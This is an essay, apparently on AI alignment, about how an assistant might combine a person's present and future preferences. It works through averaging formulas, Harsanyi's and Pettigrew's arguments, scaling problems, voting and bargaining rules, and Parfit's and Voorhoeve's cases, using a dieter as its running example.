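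This is good evidence for waiting to ask people what they think, but the preferences in the study never changed, because the researchers assigned the requirements and the participants kept them throughout. The second rating therefore reflects an idealised preference only in the narrow sense that it adds one missing fact to what the person already wanted. For the dieter, a simulation would also have to predict how a year of hunger would change the standard by which she judges her dinner. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation can remove the incentive to mislead, because the assistant's claims do not change the simulated facts about a product. Accuracy matters much more when the AI is trying to find out what someone will want. If a language model simulated both the dieter's year and her opinion of it, the simulated opinion would be another prediction to check.

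### Why idealised preferences have no test data

If an AI predicts that the dieter will want bacon next March, someone can ask her then. Researchers can also test a prediction method on old surveys by using people's earlier answers to predict their later ones. Neither check works for predictions of what she would want with full information and perfect self-control, because she will never be in that condition. A model therefore has no correct answers to train on, and nobody can calculate its error rate. More data would not fix this, because researchers would first have to decide what counts as an improvement.

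Predicting people's actual future preferences accurately does not show that an AI can predict their idealised ones. For example, an AI with an excellent model of hunger might correctly predict that thousands of dieters will give up within six months, but this would not show whether any of them would endorse giving up if they were better informed.

Researchers can still test small parts of an idealisation. They could have an AI predict how several hundred dieters would respond to accurate evidence about exercise, then show the evidence to half of them and compare the results. The second rating in Liang and colleagues' shopping study is a simple version of this test. A good result would support the AI's predictions about that evidence, but people might respond to it differently if they had also learned a hundred other things.

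A person's later endorsement is another partial check. The assistant could record its prediction that the dieter would prefer walking and moderate meals, let her read the evidence and think it over for a month, and then ask whether she agrees. If she firmly disagrees, the prediction is probably wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since she may have grown used to the new routine or been swayed by how the assistant explained it. The assistant should also ask more than once, including when she is not hungry, because the snack and kidney experiments show how much a single answer can depend on the moment.

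The AI could also check whether different reflection procedures lead the dieter to the same diet, much as it could check whether the order of arguments changes her view of liposuction. This check is less useful when one language model simulates all the procedures, because the same mistake could affect every result. The check would be more convincing if real people went through the procedures and reached the conclusions the AI had predicted for them.

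## Averaging present and future preferences

Suppose an AI has good estimates of what the dieter wants now and of what she would want in each reasonable future. It still has to turn them into one goal. The averaging formula gives the present self's utilities a share of 1 − λ and the future self's a share of λ. With several possible futures, the AI divides the future share among them according to their probabilities, so an option x scores

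U(x) = (1 − λ)·u_present(x) + λ × sum of p_i·u_i(x) over all reasonable futures i

Here u_i is the utility function she would have in future i, and p_i is the probability of that future. The probabilities add up to 1.

Leaving out the less likely futures can change the decision. The dieter now rates a Friday without bacon 70 and a Friday with bacon 40. If she gives up the diet, she will rate them 20 and 40. With λ at 0.8, an AI that considers only this future orders bacon. But suppose there is a 40% chance that she keeps to the diet and comes to rate them 80 and 30. Her expected future ratings are then 44 and 36. Averaged with her present ratings, these give 49.2 and 36.8, so an AI that considers both futures refuses to order bacon.

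### Why add the utilities

The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved a theorem in 1955 about how a society should combine its members' preferences. He assumed that society and each of its members value a gamble at the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. It follows that society's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' functions, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

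The proof is short when the members are the dieter's present and future selves. Each gamble is a point on a graph whose axes are its utility for the present self and its utility for the future self. Two gambles at the same point must get the same combined score, because both selves are indifferent between them. A coin toss between two gambles lies halfway between their points, so its combined score must be halfway between their scores. The same reasoning applies to any other odds, so the combined score must be a weighted sum of the two selves' utilities, plus a constant.

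Ruling out negative weights also requires that the AI prefer an option whenever one self prefers it and the other does not object. Even then, as Johannes Treutlein pointed out in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, the theorem does not determine the weights or how to compare one person's utilities with another's. It therefore supports the form of the averaging formula but not any particular λ.

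Some of Harsanyi's assumptions fit a society better than a single person's selves. His theorem assumes that a society has the same members whatever it decides, but a person's choice of career or family can determine which future self will exist. Each self must also have preferences about the same options. By next year, the dieter may not care what she ate tonight. Her future utility function would then give both dinners the same score, so λ would affect the choice only if it was 1.

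Pettigrew instead argues for weighted averages on the grounds that a compromise should be no further from people's attitudes than it needs to be. The dieter's ratings are 70 and 40 now, and 20 and 40 later. A compromise of 45 and 60 would be about 32 points from each self in straight-line distance, while a compromise of 45 and 40 would be only 25 points from each. Pettigrew shows that for any compromise that is not a weighted average, some other compromise is closer to every self. No compromise is closer to every self than a weighted average is.

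This argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line, as on a map, and Pettigrew defends this measure with five conditions. One is that if two people rank two options the same way, swapping one person's ratings of those options must increase the distance between the two people. But any measure of distance between selves assumes that their ratings are already on a common scale. Every weighted average also passes the argument's test, including one that gives the future self no weight.

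### When the selves disagree about the facts

People's beliefs change along with their preferences, so an AI must decide whether to average those too. Pettigrew recommends averaging only the utilities:

value of an option = sum of P(s) × A(s) over all states s

A state describes how the world turns out and what the person values at each time. P(s) is the probability that the person now assigns to state s, given that they choose the option, and A(s) is the weighted average of the utilities that their past, present and future selves assign to the result. The rule averages utilities across selves but uses only present probabilities, because all the selves want their beliefs to be accurate. A future self can object if the person considers only their present desires, but not if the person relies on their best present estimate of the truth.

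Averaging the utilities of present and future selves can lead to a choice that neither self prefers. In an example adapted from Pettigrew, the dieter is considering a cookery course that will teach either salads or roasts. Her present self gives the salad course a utility of 3 and the roasting course −5, and thinks there is a 75% chance of salads. Her future self has the opposite tastes and thinks there is a 75% chance of roasts. Staying at home has a utility of 0 for both. Each self therefore expects a utility of 1 from the course and wants to go. But the average utility is −1 whichever course is taught, so under Pettigrew's rule she stays at home.

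Pettigrew defends overruling both selves because he considers their agreement superficial. Each wants to go only because it expects a course that the other would hate, and they cannot both be right about the odds. If the chance of salads really is 75%, going has an expected value of 1 for the present self and −3 for the future self, so they no longer agree. His argument also suggests that an AI with better information than the dieter should use its own probabilities instead of hers.

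Differences in belief also limit what Harsanyi's theorem can justify. Treutlein notes that the assumption about indifference must then apply only to matters on which everyone has the same beliefs. Pettigrew cites a 1995 theorem by Philippe Mongin, which shows that for many groups whose members have different beliefs, no single set of probabilities and utilities can produce choices that always respect the members' unanimous preferences.

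Another difficulty with averaging is that the decision can depend on how the outcomes are described. In the cookery course example, if the AI's list of outcomes contains only "take the course", both selves give it 1 and the AI books a place. If the list separates salads from roasts, the average is −1 and the AI does not book. The same thing can happen to a person who updates their beliefs sensibly. Pettigrew imagines someone who might adopt a child and would come to prefer whichever temperament they had begun to expect the child to have. Not adopting is worth 1. Adopting is worth 2 if the outcomes do not mention temperament, but 0 if they do, so it is the better option only when temperament is left out.

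Pettigrew's solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail that no further detail would matter to any past, present or possible future self. This is the right standard, but it is hard for an AI to meet, because the AI must know what every possible future self would care about before it can list the outcomes.

### Putting the selves on one scale

The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. If the AI multiplies all of one self's utilities by ten, that self's preferences stay the same, but the average across both selves can change completely. The table weights both selves equally and shows the future self's utilities first on a scale from 0 to 10, then from 0 to 1.

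| Option | Present | Future, 0–10 | Average | Future, 0–1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: strict diet | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b: no diet | 0 | 10 | **5** | 1 | 0.5 |
| c: bacon on Fridays only | 0.5 | 8 | 4.25 | 0.8 | **0.65** |

The AI ends the diet if it uses the longer scale and chooses Friday bacon if it uses the shorter one. Multiplying the future self's utilities by ten has the same effect as raising λ from 0.5 to about 0.91. The AI chooses Friday bacon when λ is between about 0.38 and 0.71 on the shorter scale, but only between about 0.06 and 0.2 on the longer one. Designers who agree on a future share of one half can therefore still get different choices from the AI if they use different scales.

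In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong set aside the problem of how to check that a weight of 80 today means the same as a weight of 80 next year.

The simplest method is to give each self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1, as the right half of the table does. Pettigrew objects that a person could then raise the utility of a lemon ice cream just by imagining a new worst outcome, because everything above it would move up the scale. An AI would have the same problem whenever it added options to its list. Suppose it adds a year at a weight-loss camp, which the present self rates 0 and the future self rates −30 on the longer scale. After rescaling, the future self's utilities for a, b and c are 0.75, 1 and 0.95. The averages become 0.875, 0.5 and 0.725, so adding the camp, which neither self wants, changes the AI's choice to the strict diet.

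Harsanyi proposed using empathy to compare different people's utilities. Someone could ask whether they would rather be one person in one situation or another person in another, and use gambles between such cases to measure everyone's utilities on one scale. People facing what L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience cannot make this comparison even with their own future selves, because they cannot imagine their future outlook well enough.

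Designers could instead look for something whose value to the person has not changed. Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who is choosing between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more. Suppose she still cares as much as before about the difference between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. That difference gives her present and future selves a common unit for measuring value, but it does not give them a common zero point.

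The lack of a fixed zero matters because each career would give Aneri a different future self. She now rates police work 3 and conservation work 5. As a police officer, she would rate them 10 and 1, while as a conservation officer, she would keep her present ratings. Police work therefore averages 3(1 − λ) + 10λ and conservation work averages 5, so she should join the police if λ is above 2/7. Subtracting 6 from both of her ratings as a police officer makes them 4 and −5 without changing the preferences they represent, but police work then averages at most 4, so she should not join for any value of λ.

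Pettigrew fixes both the zero and the unit by having the person compare changes over time with differences they already recognise. Aneri might judge that police work, which she now rates 3, would gain as much value for her as the difference between two other lives that she now rates 9 and 2. Its later rating would then be 3 + 7 = 10. If she judged that conservation work, which she now rates 5, would lose as much value as a present difference of 4 points, its later rating would be 5 − 4 = 1.

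Pettigrew's method does not require anyone to report how intense their desires are in absolute terms. It is most convincing for someone looking back on a change they remember, but Aneri has to make the comparison before the change, and people are poor at predicting how they will change. An AI could ask serving police officers to compare their own past and present values, but then it would have to assume that Aneri would change as they did.

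### Averaging before or after synthesis

An AI can combine the present and future selves' preferences before it synthesises a utility function, or it can synthesise one function for each self and average the results. The order can change the outcome because Armstrong's synthesis turns any negative total into zero. If synthesis only involved addition, the order would make no difference.

Suppose the total for slimness is +1 today and will be −2 later, when the dieter strongly endorses not worrying about her weight. With equal weights, the two orders give:

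average of the results = (max(0, 1) + max(0, −2)) / 2 = 0.5

result of the average = max(0, (1 − 2) / 2) = 0

If bacon has an importance of 0.3 at both times, and she can have either slimness or bacon in full, averaging the results favours the diet, while averaging first favours the bacon. With the floor in place, averaging the results never gives a reward less importance than averaging first does.

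Armstrong's 2018 procedure averages before applying the floor, because it first replaces each preference's present weight with its expected future weight. A later rejection can therefore cancel a present preference. In the calculation above, the later self's total of −2 counts against slimness just as a wish to be fat would, until the combined total reaches zero. Armstrong added the floor to avoid treating the rejection of a preference like a preference for its opposite.

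Pettigrew gives a general reason to combine attitudes at the lower level, where the person's reasons are. If two historians each have one of the two documents needed to prove a theory, and neither knows about the other's, both will doubt the theory. Averaging their doubts would be a mistake, because the two documents together prove it. The argument supports averaging first when the later preference reflects something the dieter has learned, such as that being slim did not make her healthier, but gives much less support when she has simply stopped caring. In that case, her later indifference is no evidence that she is wrong to care today, and averaging the results at least preserves half of what her present self wants.

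### Futures that split in two

An average can also match none of the person's possible future preferences. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong considers a value whose future weight is equally likely to be 0 or 10. The AI sets the weight to 5, which differs from the person's weight by 5 in either future.

This is less of a problem when the AI has to act immediately. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of coming to love sailing, and the AI can spend their savings on a boat or a kitchen. For simplicity, this example leaves out their present preferences. The boat is worth 10 if they come to love sailing and 0 if they don't, and the kitchen is worth 4 either way. The boat is the better choice because its expected value is 5, even though no future self will value it at 5.

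Using the average is a mistake if the AI can wait. It could keep the savings for a year and buy the boat only if the person has come to love sailing. This plan is worth 10 half the time and 4 the other half, or 7 on average. An AI that has already fixed the value of sailing at 5 will value the boat at 5 whatever the person turns out to want, so it will expect no benefit from waiting and will buy the boat today.

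The formula for several futures avoids this mistake, provided the AI keeps the functions u_i separate and uses each one to judge its plan's effects in the corresponding future. Pettigrew's rule does the same by including the person's later values in each state. Armstrong's expected weight loses this information because it reduces all the futures to one number before the AI plans.

Keeping the futures separate still leaves a mismatch if the AI has to commit to one goal. Armstrong points out that a person may reasonably want to agree with their AI's goal. An AI could satisfy this wish by steering the person towards a weight of 5, which the person might find dubious. He distinguishes the wish to agree with the AI from the wish to grow as a person, which an AI could grant if someone could define it. The difficulty arises for people who want to grow and also want the AI to follow the values they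 grow into.

### Protecting the less satisfied self

In the believer's case, a large enough gain for his later self would outweigh any loss to his present one. Armstrong himself doubts that adding is right for every pair of preferences. He is content for an AI to add his concern about poverty to his concern about human extinction, even if he ends up working on only one of them. But he also wants to be generous and to read interesting books, and he would complain if the AI planned a life without one of these. For such cases he suggests a smooth minimum. With equal weights, and with the two preferences replaced by a person's two selves, it can take the form

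S = (e^(−u_present)·u_present + e^(−u_future)·u_future) / (e^(−u_present) + e^(−u_future))

The exponentials give most of the weight to whichever self has the lower utility. For example, an extreme option with a utility of 10 for the present self and 1 for the future self has a higher average than a compromise that gives each of them 5 (5.5 against 5). But the extreme option's smooth minimum is only about 1, while the compromise's is 5.

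This formula has a defect. An option that gives one self 0 and the other 1.28 scores about 0.28. An option that gives them 0 and 10 scores about 0.0005, although it is better for one self and no worse for the other. The weight on the happier self shrinks faster than its utility grows. Designers can avoid this with another smooth minimum:

S′ = −ln((e^(−u_present) + e^(−u_future)) / 2)

This gives the two options about 0.45 and 0.69, so an improvement for either self always raises the score.

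Even the corrected version conflicts with Harsanyi's assumptions. Suppose the AI can toss a fair coin to choose between an outcome worth 10 to the present self and 0 to the future self, and one with those values reversed. Each self expects 5 from the toss, and so is indifferent between it and a compromise that gives them both 5. If the AI applies the smooth minimum to each outcome, it will score the toss at 0.69 and the compromise at 5, even though neither self prefers one to the other. If it applies the smooth minimum to the selves' expected utilities, it will score the two options equally. But once the coin has landed, the result scores only 0.69, so the AI will prefer to toss again unless it takes into account that the toss was fair. This is a real drawback for Armstrong, who chose utility functions partly because they are stable.

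A smooth minimum also gives great power to a self who is hard to please. If the future self would be miserable whatever happened, the AI might take 8 points from the present self to give the future self 1. Because the AI has to identify which self is worse off, it needs a meaningful zero for each of them as well as a common unit. Armstrong suggests basing the zero on how the person sees the status quo. Some protection for the worse-off self may be worth these complications for the believer, who would be badly wronged by losing his observances entirely, but it is less useful when the selves disagree only about something minor, such as dinner.

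### Voting and bargaining among the selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson's parliament of possible selves was designed for idealised selves, but an AI could use a similar parliament to combine present and future preferences. It could give 1 − λ of the seats to the present self and divide the rest among the future selves according to their probabilities. But a simple majority vote would be a poor substitute for averaging. With λ at 0.4, the present self would hold 60% of the seats and win every vote, even when its preference was slight and the future selves' preferences were very strong.

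Pettigrew considers the Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place in each self's ranking. With the three options in the earlier table, a self's favourite gets 2 points, its second choice 1 and its last choice 0. The dieter's present self ranks them a, c, b and her future self ranks them b, c, a, so all three options tie with 2 points. Changing the scale of either self's preferences could not affect this result, because the count uses only rankings. But the count also ignores how close the options are, such as that her future self would like Friday bacon almost as much as having no diet.

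Pettigrew rejects the Borda count because it ignores how strongly voters feel. He compares two groups of three voters that have the same rankings of two options but different strengths of preference. The average utilities are 7 and 3 in one group, and 4 and 6 in the other. Any method that uses only rankings must choose the same option for both groups. Pettigrew worries less about tactical voting, because the method counts the selves' true rankings, which they cannot misreport. A person might still change their own ranking. In his example, someone's present self wants to join the police, while both possible future selves would rather work as a librarian. If the present self could learn to dislike libraries, police work would win the count.

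Letting members trade would bring back some information about how strongly they feel. The present self could give way on Sundays in return for strictness on Fridays, if Fridays mattered more to it. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard game-theoretic model of such deals, picks the option with the largest product of each side's gains over what it would get without a deal. If both selves would get 0 without a deal, the product is 1 × 0 = 0 for the strict diet, 0 for no diet, and 0.5 × 8 = 4 for Friday bacon. On the shorter scale, the product for Friday bacon is 0.4, still the largest.

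| Rule, with equal weights | Future utilities from 0 to 10 | Future utilities from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No diet | Friday bacon |
| Smooth minimum (S′) | Friday bacon | Friday bacon |
| Borda count | Tie | Tie |
| Nash bargaining | Friday bacon | Friday bacon |

Bargaining is the most attractive alternative here because it reflects how strongly each self feels without needing a common scale, but the result depends heavily on what happens if there is no deal. If the strict diet continues, the present self already has its favourite option and will not agree to anything else; the same is true of the future self if the diet lapses. An AI's designers would have to choose this fallback, and their choice could matter as much as the choice of λ.

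### Averaging over a short or long period

Armstrong's 2019 agenda lets the AI average a person's preferences over a period, whose length trades momentary urges against drift and manipulation. For a period of T days starting today, the average is

U_T(x) = (u_0(x) + u_1(x) + ... + u_(T−1)(x)) / T

where u_t is the person's utility function on day t.

Suppose the dieter always rates a Friday with bacon at 40. She rates a Friday without it at 10 if asked on a Friday night. If asked on any other day, she rates it at 70 now, but this falls steadily to 20 over the coming year and then stays there. An AI that considers only this Friday night will order bacon. Averaged over a month, her rating for going without is about 60, so the AI won't order it. Averaged over a year, the rating is 40, a tie, and over two years it is about 29, so the AI orders bacon again. It orders bacon in the first case because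 of her craving, and in the last because her outlook has changed.

Armstrong's 2018 discount factor of 999/1000 per day has a similar effect to averaging over a long period, because only about 31% of the total weight falls within the first year. For this dieter, the discounted average is about 25, so the AI orders the bacon.

If the aim is to find out what she wants now, designers can estimate a suitable period. Suppose the AI gets one answer a day, each with a random error of typical size σ, and her true rating moves by d points a day. Averaging over T days reduces the random error but adds an error from the movement, which is dT/2 on average. The expected squared error is therefore

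σ²/T + (dT/2)²

This is smallest when T is the cube root of 2σ²/d². If σ is 20 points and her rating falls by 50 points over the year, the best period is about 35 days. Keswani and colleagues found that people often changed their answers to the same question within days, so some averaging is worthwhile even for someone whose values are stable. The period should also be a whole number of weeks, because her regular Friday cravings would otherwise count too much or too little.

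The AI can rely less on forecasts if it includes the person's past preferences in the average, since it may have a record of what she said last month. But older answers may reflect views she has already abandoned for good reasons.

The calculation treats any change in her preferences as an error, which is appropriate only for estimating her present preferences. Over a longer period, the calculation will include changes from both learning and advertising, so an AI that looks more than a few weeks ahead still needs to exclude unreasonable futures before averaging.

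## How much say the future self should have

The averaging formula works with any future share λ, and the choice of λ can change what the dieter eats. Today she rates a Friday without bacon 70 and a Friday with bacon 40. Next year she will rate them 20 and 40. The assistant therefore refuses to order bacon if λ is below 0.6 and orders it if λ is above that. There are arguments for giving her later self no share, for treating every part of her life equally, and for something in between.

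### Freezing the present goal

The argument for λ = 0 comes from Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, who was replying to a small model of human inconsistency. Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, imagines a person with a long-term reward R_l and a short-term reward R_s. On each day t, the person tries to maximise

R(t) = sum of [γ_l^τ × R_l(t + τ) + γ_s^τ × R_s(t + τ)] over all τ from 0 upwards

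Here τ is the number of days ahead. The discount factor γ_s is smaller than γ_l, so short-term rewards lose value faster as τ grows. The person therefore plans for the long term but gives in when a short-term reward is close. If the two factors were equal, each new day would only rescale the sum, and the person would keep to their plans.

Suppose γ_l is 0.99 and γ_s is 0.9. If the dieter eats bacon, she gains 4 points of short-term reward immediately and loses 4 points of long-term reward 30 days later. Tonight she values the bacon at 4 and the loss at 2.96, so she eats the bacon. For next Friday, she values the bacon at 1.91 and the loss at 2.76, so she plans to refuse. When next Friday comes, she discounts from that day, so the values are again 4 and 2.96 and she eats the bacon.

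If an AI froze today's sum and followed it permanently, it would order bacon tonight and never again. The short-term reward's weight relative to the long-term one shrinks by a factor of (γ_s/γ_l)^τ, to 51% after a week, 6% after a month and 0.3% after two months. Freezing the sum therefore removes almost all of one of the two things she enjoys. Setting both discount factors to 0.99 has the opposite fault, because the AI would order bacon every Friday and short-term rewards would count for far more in her long-term plans than they do now.

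Armstrong also suggests looking at how the person sees their own lapses. If the dieter regards eating bacon as a sin, freezing may suit her. If she regards it as a quirk, the AI should design a new reward that lets her eat about as much bacon as before, or slightly less if she regards it as an indulgence.

Kosoy replied that a designer will prefer an AI that keeps the designer's current goals. The reasoning is valid, but a dieter could use the same reasoning next year to lock in the preferences they have then. Following it would therefore give control to whichever self is present when the AI is built, and the argument doesn't show why that self should have it.

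Setting λ to 0 also doesn't necessarily deny the later self a say. If the dieter now wants her later self to eat whatever she likes at that point, u_present already includes that wish. Under Kosoy's argument, the later self has exactly as much say as the present self grants, which is none in Armstrong's model.

### Equal concern for every part of life

Henry Sidgwick held that timing alone is no reason to care more about one moment of one's life than another. Pettigrew quotes a much older version of this view from Plato's *Protagoras*, where Socrates compares near pleasures to near objects, which look larger than they are.

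In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued from personal identity that someone who will need Italian in Rome in six weeks has a reason to study it now. *Nagel's Internalism*, a chapter on his view, examines the step behind this argument, which is that if I think of myself as the same person later, then my later interests are equally my interests now.

Designers who accept equal concern must still choose whether to count days or outlooks, and λ depends on which they choose. If every day counts equally and the dieter has 40 years to live, today is one day in about 14,600, so λ is above 0.9999. If each outlook counts equally, however long she holds it, λ is one half.

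*Nagel's Internalism* also objects to the argument from identity, on the grounds that people can change their minds about centrally important matters and remain the same person, so their later interests may differ from their present ones. The traveller already agrees that speaking Italian in Rome will be useful, but a devout man who will lose his faith does not agree that a life without observances will be good. Under Sidgwick's principle, he should not discount a benefit because it comes later, but the principle does not specify whether his present or future values determine what counts as a benefit.

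Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, argues that observers should judge a man's prudence by his own concept of the good, so even observers with different values should be able to agree about whether a man who devoted his life to riches lived prudently. That standard is much less clear for a man who wanted riches until he was 50 and then despised them than for one who always wanted them.

Pettigrew adds that equal weights can alienate people from their decisions, since they would have to act for distant selves with whom they share few memories or values. He also warns that, under equal weights, people would benefit from adopting whatever values are easiest to satisfy. Suppose someone in an oppressive society can either fight the oppression or learn to approve of it. If they fight, their past, present and future selves would each rate the result 6. If they learn to approve, their past and present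 selves would rate the result 2 and their future self would rate it 15. The averages are 6 and 6.33, so under equal weights they should learn to approve. Pettigrew calls some conclusions of this kind monstrous. Designers could give no weight to values that nobody should hold, but he points out that this would not cover milder cases, such as people who sell out.

### Less weight for weaker ties

Derek Parfit thought that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, beliefs and intentions. These connections can be stronger or weaker, so concern for one's future can be too. Parfit (1982) thought it too strong to claim, as some philosophers did, that people would have no reason at all to care about their future if nothing deeper connected the parts of a life.

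Pettigrew defends Parfit's view by comparing selves with other people. Most people would rather a treat went to their closest friend than to a stranger, and they may favour a near self over a distant one for the same reason. The risk of dying in the meantime cannot explain most of this preference. Someone who preferred one block of chocolate today to two in a week for that reason alone would have to think they had a 50% chance of dying within the week.

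A share based on connection would fall at an uneven rate. People soon forget an ordinary day but remember the day their first child was born. Armstrong's discount of 999/1000 per day doesn't account for this difference. A steady discount does have the advantage of never reversing a person's preferences as time passes.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that these reversals make Parfit's discounting irrational, because others can exploit them. In Pettigrew's illustration, a friend offers him a spare ticket to one of two musicals. In the morning he pays a little for *Hamilton* rather than take *In the Heights* for free, and in the afternoon he pays again to switch to *In the Heights*, the ticket he could have had for nothing. Pettigrew replies that this does not make changing one's mind irrational. If he had preferred *In the Heights* all day, he would have saved the money, but if no chance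 to switch had come up, he would have ended up with the musical that his actual morning preferences ranked lower.

An AI would face the same problem even with a constant λ, because the present self keeps changing. With λ at 0.3, the dieter's assistant currently prefers a Friday without bacon by 55 to 40, so it might sign a two-year contract for diet meals. A year later, her new present self prefers bacon, and the assistant pays to cancel. Designers could prevent this by fixing the weights permanently, but they would have to favour one date or return to equal weights. An occasional cancellation fee seems better than either.

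Pettigrew also lets the weight on a future self fall as that self's values move away from present ones. His example is Fernando, who can irrevocably pledge 10% of his pension to charity but knows that he will later want to leave the money to his children. Suppose he now rates the pledge 10 points above keeping the money, and his later self will rate it 90 points below. If the later self's weight, λ, is fixed at 0.2, the weighted average favours keeping the money by 10 points. If λ is instead 4 divided by the distance between the two ratings, which is 100, then λ is 0.04 and the pledge wins by 6 points. Under this invented rule, that margin stays the same however strongly the later Fernando objects.

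That protects Fernando from an extreme later self, which is what Pettigrew wants. It would also give less weight to a later self who had good reason to care so much. If Fernando's daughter became seriously ill, his wish to keep the money would be more intense and therefore count for less.

The averaging formula leaves out past selves, but Pettigrew argues that people sometimes owe them something. His character Blandine spent years hoping to be a musician and gave up time with friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she has offers from a band and a physics course. Because her earlier sacrifices helped her get the physics place, Pettigrew thinks she must give her old ambition at least some weight.

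This matters for an assistant that recalculates its goal each year, because by the next recalculation today's dieter will be a past self who went hungry. But Pettigrew counts something as a sacrifice only if the person neither expected a return nor sought one. If she went hungry so that her later self would stay slim, her later self owes her nothing on this account. She would have a claim only if she had meant to leave her later self free to choose.

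### The Russian nobleman

One of Parfit's examples tests all these positions. A young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. Years later, he does, and he asks her to consent. An AI that had accepted the same instruction would be in the wife's position.

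Suppose the young man rates giving the land away 10 points above keeping it, and the older man rates keeping it 20 points above giving it away. The peasants get the land if λ is below 1/3.

By Kosoy's argument, an AI built for the young man would give the land away, while one built for the older man would keep it. Equal concern for each outlook, or for each day, favours the older man, provided he lives long enough after the change. Nagel allowed an exception for someone convinced that their future values are worthless, who might refuse to give them any weight now. But if an AI accepted that exception, any sufficiently confident young person could overrule their later self.

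Parfit thinks the wife should keep her promise. Normally the person who received a promise can release the other from it, but Parfit says the husband cannot do so here because, in an ethically important sense, the older man is not the person she made the promise to. Pettigrew takes the case to show that the further apart two selves' values are, the weaker the connection between them. He would give the later self a low weight, and he reaches the same verdict about Fernando's pledge.

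*Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the case is more complex than Parfit allows and that his view would be much harder to live by. One complication is that the difference between the two selves matters in both directions. If the older man is too different from the young man to cancel his promise, it is hard to see why the young man may give away the older man's property. By the time the older man asks to revoke the promise, he is the present self, so the rule that once gave him little weight now gives little weight to the young idealist.

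Sympathy for the cause also affects most people's verdict. If a selfish young nobleman instead made his wife promise never to let him give the land away, and he later became generous, far fewer people would want her to refuse him. If the verdict changes, the original one came partly from approval of land reform. An AI that copied that verdict into λ would favour particular values, although λ is meant only to weigh the present self against the future one.

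Christine Korsgaard challenges the division of a person into separate selves in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*. She argues that people think of themselves as unified for practical reasons and need no metaphysical theory to do so. One reason is that a person with conflicting motives still has to do one thing or another. The young man's plan needed someone to inherit the estate, and he expected to be that person. On this view, he cannot treat the older man simply as a stranger, but their unity doesn't determine which of them should prevail.

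### Voorhoeve's dilemma

Some changes of preference do not require a choice between the present and future self. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* distinguishes *limited* preferences, which compare situations while a person's outlook stays the same, from *extended* preferences, which also compare outlooks. It describes a woman who cares only about pleasure and plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant. If she has come to prefer steak by then, she should have steak whatever the value of λ, because by both her old and new standards the better dinner is the one she will enjoy more.

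The difficulty arises when extended preferences change. Voorhoeve's example is Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school and become a successful banker with a banker's values. Paul rates lives from 0 to 1 by the gambles he would accept between the best and worst ones. As an artist, he rates his present life 0.8 and the banker's life 0.3. As a banker, he would rate the banker's life 1. Voorhoeve assumes that nobody would coerce or deceive Paul into the change.

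Judging each life by the preferences Paul would have while living it favours banking, by 1 to 0.8. But this leaves out his present interest in shaping who he becomes. Anything that helped him stay an artist would count for less than whatever made him easier to satisfy. Voorhoeve thinks the interest in shaping who we become is central to commitments such as friendship, since being a good friend includes wanting to go on caring about the friend.

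Judged by Paul's present preferences, life as an artist scores 0.8 and life as a banker 0.3. But if he became a banker anyway, the same standard would count turning him back into an artist as an improvement, even though he would no longer hold those preferences and would see the change as a loss.

Averaging does not resolve the dilemma. The formula gives banking a score of 0.3(1 − λ) + λ and art a score of 0.8, assuming that Paul's rating of art stays the same if he remains an artist. Banking scores higher when λ is above 5/7. Voorhoeve also considers weighting preferences by how long a person holds them. If Paul spent 30 years as an artist and then 10 as a banker, this weighting would imply that evening classes in art appreciation improved his life, even though he saw no value in them. Voorhoeve concludes that any compromise will combine the drawbacks of the two methods.

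This is a strong objection to any claim that an average fully respects both selves. It is weaker against averaging as a compromise, because it may be better for each self to lose part of what it wants than for one to lose everything. Voorhoeve would judge welfare by a list of goods that people with very different values recognise, including health, family life and the means to develop the tastes they want to have. An AI could use such a list to protect what both Pauls need, such as good health, but not to choose his career.

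If the dieter's taste for bacon were the only thing changing, her assistant could follow her taste. But she is also exchanging one ideal, being disciplined, for another, living comfortably with her foibles, and this change is what makes λ matter.

### Whether better information earns more weight

A later self often knows more, but an AI can use that knowledge without raising λ, the later self's share. With de Font-Reaulx's method, it can correct the dieter's false beliefs about her health and recalculate her present preferences. If it also raised λ because her later self would know these facts, it would count the same information twice.

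Experience is harder to separate. A dieter will know next year what six hungry months are like, which no report can fully tell her today. That justifies giving her later opinion extra weight on how unpleasant dieting is, but not on whether self-discipline is worth the unpleasantness, unless experience also makes people better judges of value. Pettigrew doubts that a general policy of deferring to better-informed selves can work, because it would require a single correct set of values for them to discover. Later selves can also know less, as when someone who has been comfortable for 20 years has forgotten what poverty was like.

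Later approval also doesn't show that someone has learned anything. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at about 40. The risk disappears if she waits three months. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that particular child so much that she will be glad she did not wait. Her gladness will come from attachment, and she already knows the medical facts that favour waiting. An AI that raised λ whenever a later self would approve would give her bad advice.

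### Letting the person set the share

The designers could ask the person how much say their future self should have. Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness but would like to value frivolity a little more, so he might give a more playful future self a large say, whereas the nobleman would give his future self none. Their answers suggest that an AI should use a different λ for each kind of change, depending on whether the person would welcome the resulting future self.

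But if the present self alone sets λ, the later self has only as much say as the present self gives it, which is Kosoy's position again. Pettigrew also thinks that preferences about preferences would have too much authority if they decided everything, because they could override the person's other preferences.

An AI could instead consult both selves. Suppose the present self thinks λ should be a and the later self thinks it should be b. If each answer gets the weight that λ itself assigns to that self, then

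λ = (1 − λ)·a + λ·b, so λ = a / (1 + a − b)

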